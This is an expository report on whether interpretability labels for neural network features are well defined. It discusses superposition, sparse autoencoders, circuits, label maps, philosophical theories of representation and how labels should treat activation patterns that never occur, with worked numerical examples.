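# Are the labels that interpretability research gives to neural network features well defined?

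## What are features, circuits and labels?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's internal numbers, which come with no description of what they do. Researchers therefore pick out parts of the network, give them short descriptions such as "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge" or "legal clauses", and explain what the network does by how those parts interact. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) calls these "concept descriptions"; this report calls them labels. An explanation that relies on labels can be no better than the labels, and it is not obvious what makes a label correct, or whether there is always a fact that determines if it is.

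### Activations and activation space

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers. In the simplest case, each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. An internal unit's activation is the number it takes on a given input. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a unit has a separate activation at each token.

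The activations of d units on one input form a list of d numbers, called an activation pattern. This list is a point in a d-dimensional space, the activation space ℝᵈ. The activation space of two units is a plane, while that of a layer in a large language model has thousands of dimensions. The space contains every possible list of d numbers, including many that no input produces.

Most present-day language models are transformers, whose main components read from one running vector per token, called the residual stream, and add their results back to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that a meaningful part of the residual stream may lie along any direction, because no nonlinear function acts on its axes separately. The individual axes do have a special status inside a feed-forward block, the sub-layer that transforms each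 token's vector on its own, because a nonlinear function there acts on each unit separately.

### Three things called a feature, and a fourth outside the network

The oldest candidate for a meaningful part is the neuron, a single unit in a feed-forward block. Feldhus and Kopf count a neuron as firing when its activation is positive. A direction is more general. It is a vector φ in activation space, and its activation on an input x is the projection φᵀh(x), a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation pattern h(x). A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Researchers also look for features among the units of a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites activations in terms of a larger set of learned units. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe calling these units "features" as the dominant current usage, and find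 that the word is also used for the nodes of circuits.

All of these lie inside the network, but "feature" is also used for things outside it. The philosopher Iwan Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, documented both uses in two founding papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) wrote that "Features are connected by weights", which places features in the network. Yet they also described neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", and a dog's head is in the picture. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, mostly use the word for things outside the network, giving "the color red, a left-facing curve, or a dog snout" as examples of visual features. But they also write that curve detectors turn up reliably across vision models "and so are a feature". Recent papers still use the word in both ways. *When the Coffee Feature Activates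 on Coffins* (2026) reserves it for a sparse autoencoder's unit, while *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) applies it to the human-interpretable properties that activations encode.

Philosophers of mind use "vehicle" for the internal thing that does the representing and "content" for the external thing it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that this distinction yields two research questions, one about which contents a model represents and one about which parts of it carry them. Philosophers have rival theories of what gives a vehicle its content. From here on, "feature" means the internal part, treated as one variable, and "concept" means the property of the input or the world that a label names.

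Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts. They allow for concepts that a network relies on but people have no word for. Any short English label can only approximate such a concept.

Their definition of a feature is more troublesome because it assumes that some concept fits every feature. They define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and causally affects that concept's presence or expression. Joshi and colleagues treat a feature as just a subspace, and leave it to evidence whether the subspace means anything. This definition suits an inquiry into labels better, because it allows a feature to exist while every label for it is wrong. No definition is generally accepted, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports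 that the field still lacks satisfying formal definitions.

A commenter on Williams's post pointed out that researchers find some features through statistical regularities in the activations and others through their effect on the network's whole computation, and that these two methods may not find the same features.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons would be the most convenient features to label, and some respond to a single recognisable thing, but Elhage and colleagues found that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to people. A label that names only one of these concepts is wrong about the rest of the neuron's activity, while a label that lists them all may be accurate but explains little.

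The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than a layer has dimensions by using directions that overlap. Part of the argument is that features cannot each have their own neuron if there are more features than neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes this point, then considers a small case with three colours and two dimensions. The three directions could be at 120 degrees to each other, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). The activation pattern is the sum of the directions of the colours present, and projecting it onto each direction gives a reading for that colour.

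| Colours present | Activation pattern | Red reading | Green reading | Blue reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one colour is present, its reading is 1, and a ReLU can remove the negative readings of the other two. When two are present, their readings each fall to one half. When all three are present, the directions cancel and the pattern is the same as for no colour. The first neuron rises for red and falls for green and blue, while the second rises for green and falls for blue, so neither neuron stands for a colour.

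Such a scheme helps only if few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on synthetic data in which five features of unequal importance had to fit into two dimensions, and varied how often each feature occurred. When features were frequently active, the network represented only the two most important. When they were sparse, it represented more than two, despite the interference between them. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* describes the regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible combinations of active features.

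Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues stress that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, citing 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

If features overlap, a method for finding them has to be able to return more directions than there are dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this in two steps. An encoder E turns an activation pattern h into a longer list of numbers z = E(h), often four to eight times as long, in which most entries are zero. A decoder D then multiplies each non-zero entry by a learned direction and adds up the results, so as to recover h. In the standard version, training minimises the average over many inputs of

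‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the other term penalises activity in z, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of z is one SAE unit and therefore one feature to label.

This formula does not refer to concepts. Researchers use sparsity as a proxy for interpretability, but Sharkey and colleagues doubt that it is a good one. In one of their examples, a unit seems to respond to words beginning with "e". If the SAE also has a unit for "elephant", it can make its activations sparser by leaving the general unit off for that word. The obvious label, "begins with e", is then nearly right, and an observer who never tries "elephant" will not notice the exception. The units also depend on the size of the SAE. A larger one may have separate units for Siamese and Persian cats where a smaller one has a single unit for cats. Williams and colleagues observe that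 researchers lack a principled basis for choosing between such decompositions, and Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, conclude that researchers should treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis in its own right.

SAEs also lose some of the information in the activations they reconstruct. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Gao and colleagues replaced activations in the language model GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million units. GPT-4's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Even a perfect set of labels for those units would therefore have missed much of the information GPT-4 was using.

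### Circuits

One can infer little about a network's behaviour from a single feature's label without knowing what the feature is connected to. A circuit is a part of the network's computational graph that researchers think produces some behaviour. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges represent the flow of information between them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) requires a circuit to contain at least one path from inputs to outputs.

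Their example is a vision network that recognises rectangles. Some of its modules detect edges, others detect right angles, and a final component applies a logical AND, so the network outputs "yes" only if four right angles are present. The explanation has to give both the algorithm (edges, then right angles, then AND) and the location of each step in the network.

In a well-known study, Wang and colleagues examined how the small language model GPT-2 completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone. The correct completion is "Mary". The circuit they found, which Feldhus and Kopf reproduce, consists of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Its labels describe what the heads do, which the connections between them would not show. For example, "duplicate token heads" register the repeated name, and "name mover heads"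 copy a name to the output.

### The label map

"Right angle" is a phrase, and the network contains only numbers. Something has to connect them: a rule that takes an activation pattern and returns a value of the concept, such as "present" or "absent". This rule is the label map. For a group of k units, Méloux and colleagues write it as a function

τ : ℝᵏ → {f₀, …, fₘ}

where f₀ to fₘ are the possible values of the concept, and they require that at least one activation pattern lead to each value. They also want the maps in a circuit to be consistent. One can run the network from the corner units to the final unit and then apply the label map, or apply the label map to the corner units and then the algorithm's AND, and both routes should end at the same value.

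The labels on a circuit's inputs can imply a different output from the one the circuit computes. Suppose four corner units have activations c₁ to c₄ between 0 and 1, and a final rectangle unit computes r = ReLU(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ − 3). If the activations are only ever 0 or 1, the final unit computes AND. Now suppose a corner counts as present when its activation is at least 0.5, and a rectangle counts as present when r is at least 0.5. If every corner unit is at 0.7, all four corners count as present, which implies a rectangle, but r is 0, so the rectangle counts as absent.

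A higher t does not help. When three corner units are at 1 and the last is at c, r equals c, so consistency requires s to be at least t. When all four are exactly at t, r is at most 4t − 3 (or zero), which must be at least s. Both conditions hold only when t = 1, and then any activation even slightly below 1 counts as a missing corner.

The labels do work if the map omits the middle range. If it covers only corner activations up to 0.1 ("absent") or from 0.9 upwards ("present"), then r is at most 0.1 when any corner is missing and at least 0.6 when none is, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the cases. Méloux and colleagues show such a gap in an illustration, where the map for one feature covers certain intervals of activation and leaves others without a value, although their written definition assigns a value to every pattern in ℝᵏ. The domain of a label is the set of patterns to which its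 map assigns a value.

### What "well defined" could demand

In mathematics, a function is well defined if it has a definite domain and gives exactly one value for each member of that domain. A label could meet the same standard, but someone who labels an SAE unit "legal clauses" would have to state which activations the label covers. For example, they would have to say whether it covers very weak activations, or activations that an experimenter sets by hand and no text produces.

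The label map would also have to return a single value for every pattern in that domain. In the three-colour example, an input with all three colours and an input with none both produce the pattern (0, 0), so a label map for red that covers this pattern must be wrong about one of the two inputs.

Anyone could satisfy both demands by writing out a table of patterns and values without looking at what the network does. So there must also be a way to show that a label is wrong, and this depends on what the label claims. If an automated system wrote the label from example texts, researchers can test whether it predicts when the feature activates on new text. Joshi and colleagues argue that a successful prediction supports a claim about when the feature is active but does not establish its causal role. Similarly, Hu and colleagues point out that information can be present in a representation without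 contributing to the behaviour. Refuting a claim about how the network uses a feature requires intervening on the network, for example by giving the feature the activation it has on a different input.

Finally, one can require that no incompatible rival does equally well. Méloux and colleagues use the statistical term "identifiability" for the case where only one explanation meets a fixed standard. They call two explanations incompatible if they share a goal and a way of simplifying the network but posit different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Many differences between labels are harmless by this test. For example, "cats" and "Siamese cats" may both be right at different levels of detail.

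Researchers disagree about whether it is reasonable to ask for a unique decomposition. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and expect different ones to serve different purposes, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. This view is persuasive when the purposes differ, but it helps less when two label maps address the same question at the same level of detail and assign opposite values to the same activation pattern.

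## Do labels describe the network or the observer's reading of it?

Two people can assign opposite values to the same physical state without disagreeing about any measurement. Suppose an electronic gate has two inputs and one output, and the output voltage is high when both inputs are high and low otherwise. An engineer who calls high voltage "1" will say that the gate computes AND, since the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. An engineer who calls low voltage "1" will say that it computes OR, since the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1.

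| Input A | Input B | Output | If high is "1" | If low is "1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The engineers agree about every voltage and about what would happen if someone changed the voltage on a wire, so no experiment on the gate could show that one of them is wrong. The label "AND" is correct only under a convention about which voltage counts as "1", and the gate's physical properties don't determine that convention.

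If labels on neural network features are like this, "legal clauses" reflects the researcher as much as the network. But the corner units in Méloux and colleagues' rectangle detector respond to pictures, and a picture either contains a right angle or does not. If a corner unit's activation is high for pictures with a right angle, "right angle absent" is a false description of high activation. Someone could still turn the detector's AND into an OR by reading low activation as 1. But 1 would then stand for "absent", and the OR would mean "if any corner is absent, so is the rectangle", which is the AND in other words. The swap is harmless because the labels are about something outside the network. It is harder to say what ties a label to one outside thing rather than another, and some philosophers deny that anything in a physical system does.

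### Triviality arguments

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. Ma and Kanai (2026) trace this kind of argument from Putnam to the present in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*.

Suppose a stone warming in the sun passes through four temperatures, t₁ to t₄, without repeating any. If we map t₁ and t₃ to state A, and t₂ and t₄ to state B, the stone implements a machine that alternates between A and B. If we instead map t₁ and t₂ to A, and t₃ and t₄ to B, it implements a machine that spends two steps in A and then two in B. Which machine the stone implements depends only on the mapping, as long as its temperature keeps changing.

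John Searle argued in 1992 that syntax is not intrinsic to physics, because people can read the same physical states in incompatible ways. On this view, a physical state is a symbol only for someone who treats it as one.

The most recent version of the argument comes from Lerchner (2026). As Ma and Kanai present it, a single record of a voltage changing over time can be labelled as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, as the same music backwards and inverted, or as a series of stock-market prices. Someone has to divide the continuous signal into a finite alphabet, and the symbols come from this "mapmaker". Lerchner holds that even identifying a physical state as a "hidden state" involves such labelling. He is arguing against the idea that computation could give rise to consciousness, which is also Ma and Kanai's main concern, but the premise about labelling would apply equally to feature labels.

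### What causal structure rules out

The stone's mapping fits only what the stone actually did, but a machine's rule also covers what would have happened in other circumstances. If a cloud had covered the sun, the stone might have stayed at t₂. Under the mapping, the machine would then have stayed in B, although its rule requires it to alternate.

David Chalmers used this point in a 1996 reply, arguing that a system implements a machine only if it would also have followed the machine's rule in circumstances that did not arise. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a further part of his proposal. The machine's state should be a list of components, each corresponding to a part of the system, and the causal relations among those parts should mirror the machine's rules.

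A neural network can meet these demands, and researchers can test whether it does by intervening on its units. Most arbitrary mappings would fail, but Geiger and colleagues discuss a recent theorem that causal demands still allow any algorithm if there is no limit on how complex the mapping can be.

The gate passes Chalmers's test under both readings, because "AND" and "OR" both give correct predictions for every possible input voltage. His requirement excludes mappings that misdescribe how the parts affect one another, but it allows a correct description to have a second set of names.

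Ma and Kanai distinguish interpreting a state from implementing a computation. An observer interprets a state by, for example, reading a voltage as "1" or a hidden vector as "cat". Whether a system implements a computation depends on how its states cause later states, including after an intervention. Engineers decide what to call a transistor's voltages and where "high" begins, but whether a given voltage opens the next gate depends on the device.

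They then separate three decisions, or "tiers", that go into describing a system. Applied to the gate, they look like this:

| Decision | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| What to call the states | High voltage is "1" | The observer's convention |
| Which variables to consider and which interventions to allow | The voltages on the three wires, but not the temperature of the casing | Theory, which experiments can correct |
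| How finely to divide the states | 4.6 volts and 5 volts count as one state | How the gate responds, once the variables are in place |

On their analysis, Lerchner's argument succeeds only for names. They consider the objection that choosing the permitted interventions is itself a choice of alphabet, and reply that a bad choice of this kind leads to failed predictions, while renaming "high" as "low" never does. For example, an engineer who groups 0.2 volts with 5 volts will wrongly expect the gate to respond to both in the same way.

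The reply is convincing, but the observer still has to make some choices. Ma and Kanai concede that a system does not select its own boundary or variables, and that rival criteria for the right level of detail may conflict. Researchers face these decisions when they choose between neurons and SAE units, or between a small SAE and a large one. Experiments can count against some of the options without narrowing them to one.

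So a claim such as "when these two units are active, that one becomes active as well" describes causal structure and does not depend on the observer's interpretation. The label "cat" is less clearly independent of interpretation. Ma and Kanai list it beside "1" as a product of interpretation, but nobody can be wrong to call 5 volts "1", whereas labeling a feature "cat" is a mistake if the feature is active on dogs and inactive on cats. Their account allows for this difference, because it counts a system's causal relations to kinds of things in its environment as part of the system's own structure. They do not settle whether those relations help determine what the system computes.

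### Where a feature's content could come from

If "cat" is more than a name, something other than a researcher's choice must connect the feature with cats. The least demanding candidate is statistical dependence. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a notion of representation in which an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, even if the system never uses the information. By this standard, your heart rate represents how excited or anxious you are.

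This standard does not depend on the observer, but it allows too many labels. A feature that is active on pictures of cats also carries information about fur, whiskers and sofas. Jerry Fodor raised a deeper difficulty in 1987, which he called the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a brain state that occurs when someone sees a dog, and sometimes when they see a horse in poor light. The state correlates better with "dog, or horse in poor light" than with "dog". If it means the former, the horse does not cause an error, though we would like to say that it does. Any error can be explained away like this, by widening the label to include whatever caused it.

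Causal role narrows the choice of label. Geiger and colleagues use a task in which a child or a network sees two pairs of objects and must decide whether the same relation holds in both. The answer is yes if each pair contains two identical objects, or if each contains two different ones. A simple algorithm has a variable B₁ for whether the first two objects are the same, a variable B₂ for whether the last two are, and a final step that checks whether B₁ and B₂ agree. If we take for granted what the inputs and outputs stand for, B₂'s position between them determines what it stands for.

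A network that implements the algorithm can inherit that content. Geiger and colleagues constructed one by hand, in which two hidden units compare the last two inputs:

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄)  and  h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

For inputs of 0 or 1, both units are at 0 if the inputs are equal, and if the inputs differ, one unit is at 1 and the other at 0. The label map returns "same" if the two activations are equal and "different" otherwise.

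Here the labels depend on both sides of a variable's causal role (how the inputs determine it and what it affects). Suppose someone swaps "same" and "different" in both B₁ and B₂. The final step gives the same answers as before, because two variables agree exactly when their opposites agree. Researchers can therefore tell which value of B₂ means "same" only from its connection with the inputs, not from what happens after it.

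A state's causal role also may not settle how broad its label should be. A child who succeeds with shapes and faces may have a state for sameness in general, or only within a limited range of objects. Geiger and colleagues suggest testing the child with new objects, such as arrows that point up or down. If the child fails with these, the label "same" was too broad.

Another family of theories explains what a state represents by its history. Landau and Keren summarise Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske as holding that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that it has this function because selection favoured creatures that used such states successfully. On this account, a state can mean "dog" because its response to dogs explains why creatures have it. An occasional response to a horse in poor light counts as an error because such responses contributed nothing to the creatures'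 success.

Networks do not evolve biologically, but Nicholas Shea argues that learning can also establish functions. In a network, training would do the selecting. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss. A feature that persists because it reduced the loss has something like a function. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, observes that such functions are easier to specify for artificial systems than for living ones, because engineers train artificial systems on an explicit objective. Yet language models usually go through several stages of training with different objectives, and people use them for tasks that no stage targeted. She also finds it unclear whether a model's adaptation to examples in its prompt can establish a function.

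Donald Davidson's "Swampman" example shows an odd consequence of historical theories. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact physical duplicate of a person. The duplicate has no history, so on the classical theory its internal states represent nothing. Shea accepts this for the duplicate's first moments, but thinks it would acquire representations as it learned from feedback.

The counterpart for networks would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights. Every experiment on activations would give the same results for both networks, but labels based on selection would be true only of the trained one. A researcher who treats a label as a summary of what such experiments can reveal is defining it by something closer to causal role. Training history can still serve as evidence, because it may show which of two labels better explains why a feature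 formed.

A label based on selection is even harder to justify for an SAE unit, because the SAE's training objective produced the unit, not the network's. The label would have to apply to the direction in the network that the unit picks out, and someone would have to show that the network's own training favoured that direction.

Williams and colleagues also mention theories that explain content by a structural correspondence between internal activity and the outside world, and they ask whether a feature's content might also depend on its relations to other features. The theories differ on what makes the label "cat" correct, but under each of them it is something other than the labeler's choice.

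### Harding's three criteria

Harding turns ideas that many theories of representation share into tests. She divides a network at some layer into an earlier part, which turns inputs into activations, and a later part, which turns activations into outputs. On her account, activations at that layer represent a property in a task if they carry information about the property, if the network uses this information for the task, and if the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. She offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation because philosophers disagree about the details.

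To test for information, researchers train a probe, a classifier that predicts the property from the activations. Harding measures information as the mutual information between the property Z and the activations h,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before one sees the activations and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a successful probe guarantees a minimum amount of information. For instance, if half the words in a text are nouns and half are verbs, H(Z) is 1 bit. An expected loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about which is which.

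To test whether the network uses information about a property, researchers remove that information and leave information about other properties intact. If the network was using it, the output gets worse. To test whether an activation misrepresents the input, researchers change the activation so that it indicates the property's true value. If the activation was misrepresenting the input, the output gets better.

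In one of Harding's imaginary examples, the language model BERT judges whether sentences are grammatical. It wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. Suppose BERT has a feature that is active on most verbs and few nouns, so someone labels it "verb". A probe on this feature can tell most verbs from nouns, which shows that the feature carries information about the distinction. If BERT judges grammar less well when researchers set the feature to a value that indicates neither, that shows that BERT uses this information. If BERT accepts the sentence about John when they lower the feature's activation on "waltzes" to its usual value for nouns, that shows that the feature was misrepresenting the word as a verb.

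Harding's account also partly answers Lerchner. She agrees that a single activation carries no information by itself, because a message is informative only relative to a way of decoding it. With the voltage record, the decoder was a person with a code book. With a feature, Harding treats the later layers of the network as the decoder, so the information depends on how they respond to a high or low activation. Nobody can read this response directly off the weights, so she uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers. She allows only plausible probes (linear ones if the later layers are linear, for example) and requires an intervention to affect all of them in the right way. She leaves open exactly which probes qualify. Researchers have to use their judgement here, but they are estimating how the later layers respond, so they can be wrong in a way they couldn't be if they were only choosing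 a convention.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that if representation is relative to a task, claims about it lose generality and explain less. The paper also rejects misrepresentation as a criterion, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. The first objection exposes a gap in most labels, which don't specify a task. The label "verb" might be accurate for how BERT judges grammar but not for how it answers questions. Giving up misrepresentation would create a bigger problem. If a feature could never misrepresent an input, every unexpected activation would be evidence against the label, and a correct label would have to cover even accidental activations.

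### Is the feature wrong, or the label?

The "verb" feature is active on "waltzes", which is a noun in the sentence about John. We can say either that the feature misrepresents the word, or that the label is wrong and the feature stands for "word that can be a verb", which is true of "waltzes".

Harding's test does not show which of these descriptions is correct. If lowering the activation leads BERT to accept the sentence, a defender of "can be a verb" will say that the feature was right and that the later layers wrongly processed a possible verb as an actual one.

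Evidence about other words can help decide between "verb" and "can be a verb". If high activation is normally enough to make the later layers respond as they do to verbs, then "verb" describes the feature's role and its activation on "waltzes" is an error. If the response also depends on the neighbouring words, so that a possible verb has a different effect after "the" than after "they", then "can be a verb" is the better label. A fuller version of Harding's paper supports this approach. It calls a representation incorrect if, when the later part of the network interacts with it in the usual way, the network processes the input as though it had a property that it lacks. This usually, but not always, makes the output worse.

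The exceptions may also follow a pattern. For example, in a test text the feature might be active on 1,000 verbs and 30 nouns, each of which can also be a verb. If the text contains only 32 such nouns, "can be a verb" predicts the exceptions almost perfectly, and the original label, "verb", was wrong. If the text contains 600, the new label is wrong about 570 of them, so keeping "verb" and accepting 30 errors is more accurate.

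Geiger and colleagues describe a harder version. A network matches the same-or-different algorithm except on one pair of objects. These objects differ, but they put the rest of the network into the state that normally follows identical objects, so it gives the wrong answer. It is natural to say that the part corresponding to B₂ misrepresents this pair, but that requires preferring the original algorithm to a more accurate one. A second algorithm, whose variable B₂* has the exception built in, describes the network perfectly and implies no misrepresentation.

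They suggest some reasons for that preference. A larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, and a simpler algorithm may predict new cases better. Correction depends on facts about the system, since further training will tend to remove the wrong answer if it increases the loss. Simplicity looks more like a standard that people bring, but anyone can test its results by checking which algorithm does better on inputs that nobody used when writing it.

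Even so, the evidence may not decide between two labels. If the training text hardly ever used words like "waltzes" as nouns, the labels "verb" and "can be a verb" explain equally well why the feature formed. Harding notes that philosophers disagree about errors caused by a change in the inputs while the network works as before, and some deny that these are misrepresentations. If the later layers' responses and the results on new text also fail to separate the labels, there may be no fact about which is correct, even though there is a fact about everything the feature does.

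Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic. They argue that a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives for each layer closely match the network's own. This standard is useful for comparing numerical values, but a label such as "verb" is not numerical, so someone has to supply a label map before the comparison can begin. The "waltzes" case leaves in doubt which map to choose.

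### Identifying a feature without interpreting it

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless this is true. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, ask what researchers could still do if some features encoded distinctions that people have no adequate concept for.

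One answer separates designating a feature from interpreting it. Designating a feature means specifying which internal structure one means, for example by an identifier, a set of coordinates or the procedure that isolates it. Interpreting a feature means expressing the distinction it encodes in human concepts. On this view, researchers have identified a feature once they can locate it, reproduce its activations and intervene on it with stable effects, and none of this requires a label.

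Part of their case for features beyond human concepts is a counting argument. The finite descriptions that people could write are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. If there are infinitely many activation patterns, the sets of patterns are not countable. Each set is a possible distinction between patterns, so some distinctions have no finite description. Real networks store numbers with finite precision, so they have only some finite number N of patterns and 2ᴺ sets of them. All of these sets have descriptions in principle, but most of the descriptions would be far too long to use. Twenty units that can each be on or off have about a million patterns, and the number of sets of those patterns has more than 300,000 digits.

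Almost all of these sets are arbitrary, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that the argument does not show that any trained network uses a distinction people cannot describe. They propose searching for features that have stable activations and causal effects but get weak or inconsistent interpretations. However, a poor labelling method would produce the same evidence, and so might a feature that responds to several ordinary concepts at once. They also point to a bias in the opposite direction. Most methods start from a human concept or judge a feature by whether people can label it, so the published features would look familiar even if networks also contained unfamiliar ones.

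Ordinary labels often both identify a feature and describe what it represents. In "we increased the Golden Gate Bridge feature and the answers changed", the label only needs to identify the feature, so the number of the SAE unit would work just as well. The sentence stays true even if the feature represents suspension bridges in general. In "the answer mentioned San Francisco because this feature detected the Golden Gate Bridge", the label is part of the explanation, so the explanation is wrong if the label is wrong.

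## Must a label cover activation patterns that are contradictory or never occur?

Some digital devices store each decimal digit as four bits, a scheme called binary-coded decimal. Of the sixteen possible patterns, 0000 to 1001 stand for the digits 0 to 9, and the remaining six, 1010 to 1111, stand for no digit. Leaving those six without a meaning doesn't make the code for the other ten any less well defined.

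A circuit will still produce an output if it receives 1011. Suppose a designer needs a wire that goes high for 9 and stays low for the other digits. Among the ten valid patterns, only 1001 has a 1 in both the first and the last position, so the designer can feed those two bits into an AND gate and ignore the middle two. The wire will also go high for 1011, 1101 and 1111. Engineers call such patterns "don't care" cases, because the designer can choose whichever response to them saves parts. One could say that 1011 means 9 in this circuit, or that it means nothing and just has the same effect as 9.

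Neural networks have "don't care" cases too. Training adjusts the weights based on the network's behavior on the training inputs, so its response to a pattern that no input produces is a by-product of that training. But experimenters can produce such patterns by intervening on the activations, and they often use the results as evidence for a label.

### A network with one impossible pattern

The network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand for the same-or-different task, two of whose units appeared above, is small enough to check completely. Let each input be 0 or 1. The first hidden layer has two units for each pair of objects:

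h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄),  h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Write a for h₁ + h₂ and b for h₃ + h₄. Then a is 0 if the first two objects are equal and 1 if they differ, and b does the same for the other pair. The remaining layers compute

y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

where y = 0 means that both pairs show the same relation and a positive y means that they don't. One version of the paper prints the last weights as +0.99, but with that sign two unequal pairs would give y = 1.98, which is the wrong answer. A larger version of the example in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on matching algorithms to networks, has the minus sign. With it, the network is right in all four cases:

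| First pair | Second pair | a | b | Before the ReLU | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | same relation |
| unequal | equal | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | different relations |
| equal | unequal | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | different relations |
| unequal | unequal | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | same relation |

The obvious label for h₁ is "first is larger", and for h₂ "second is larger". Both labels are correct for every input. But if both units were at 1, together the labels would mean that each object is larger than the other. No input produces this pattern, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ cannot both be positive.

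One can also label the two units as a pair. Geiger and colleagues' label map returns "same" if h₁ = h₂. Someone else might prefer one that returns "same" only if both units are 0.

| (h₁, h₂) | Inputs that produce it | "Same" if equal | "Same" if both are 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | x₁ = x₂ | same | same |
| (1, 0) | x₁ larger | different | different |
| (0, 1) | x₂ larger | different | different |
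| (1, 1) | none | same | different |

The maps agree on every activation pattern that an input can produce, so running the network on more inputs will never separate them, but an intervention will. The following calculation is not in Geiger and colleagues' paper, but it uses only their formulas. If the second pair is equal, then b = 0, and setting h₁ and h₂ to 1 by hand gives a = 2 and y = 2 − 1.98 = 0.02. The output is positive, as it is when only one pair is equal, so the later layers are responding as they do when the first pair is "different". With the same intervention and an unequal second pair, b = 1 and the sum before the ReLU is 1 − 2.97, so y = 0, which is also the output when the first pair is "different".

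"Same if equal" gives the wrong value at (1, 1), if it is supposed to give any value there. The problem also arises for more ordinary patterns, because researchers sometimes replace activations with their average over many inputs. The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), where the two units are equal, so "same if equal" returns "same" for an average of two "different" patterns. The later layers depend only on a, which is 1 here, so they respond exactly as they do to (1, 0).

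### What to do with the pattern

One could leave (1, 1) out of the label's domain, as binary-coded decimal leaves out 1011. The label map is then partial, meaning that it assigns values to only some patterns. This fits how the network got its weights, and it makes the two maps in the table identical. However, the label then gives no prediction for an experiment that sets both units to 1.

Another policy is to give every pattern the value that matches its effect on later layers. This makes (1, 1) "different", but it doesn't work for every pattern. If both units are 100, then a = 200. When b = 0, y is 2, and the first pair again counts as "different". When b = 1, the sum before the ReLU is 199 − 198.99, so y is 0.01. That output means the two relations differ, and the second pair is "different", so the first pair has to count as "same". This one pattern therefore gets two values, depending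 on activity elsewhere in the network.

Downstream effects don't help with the labels on the single units. The later layers receive only the sum of h₁ and h₂, so their response to (1, 1) can't show which object is larger.

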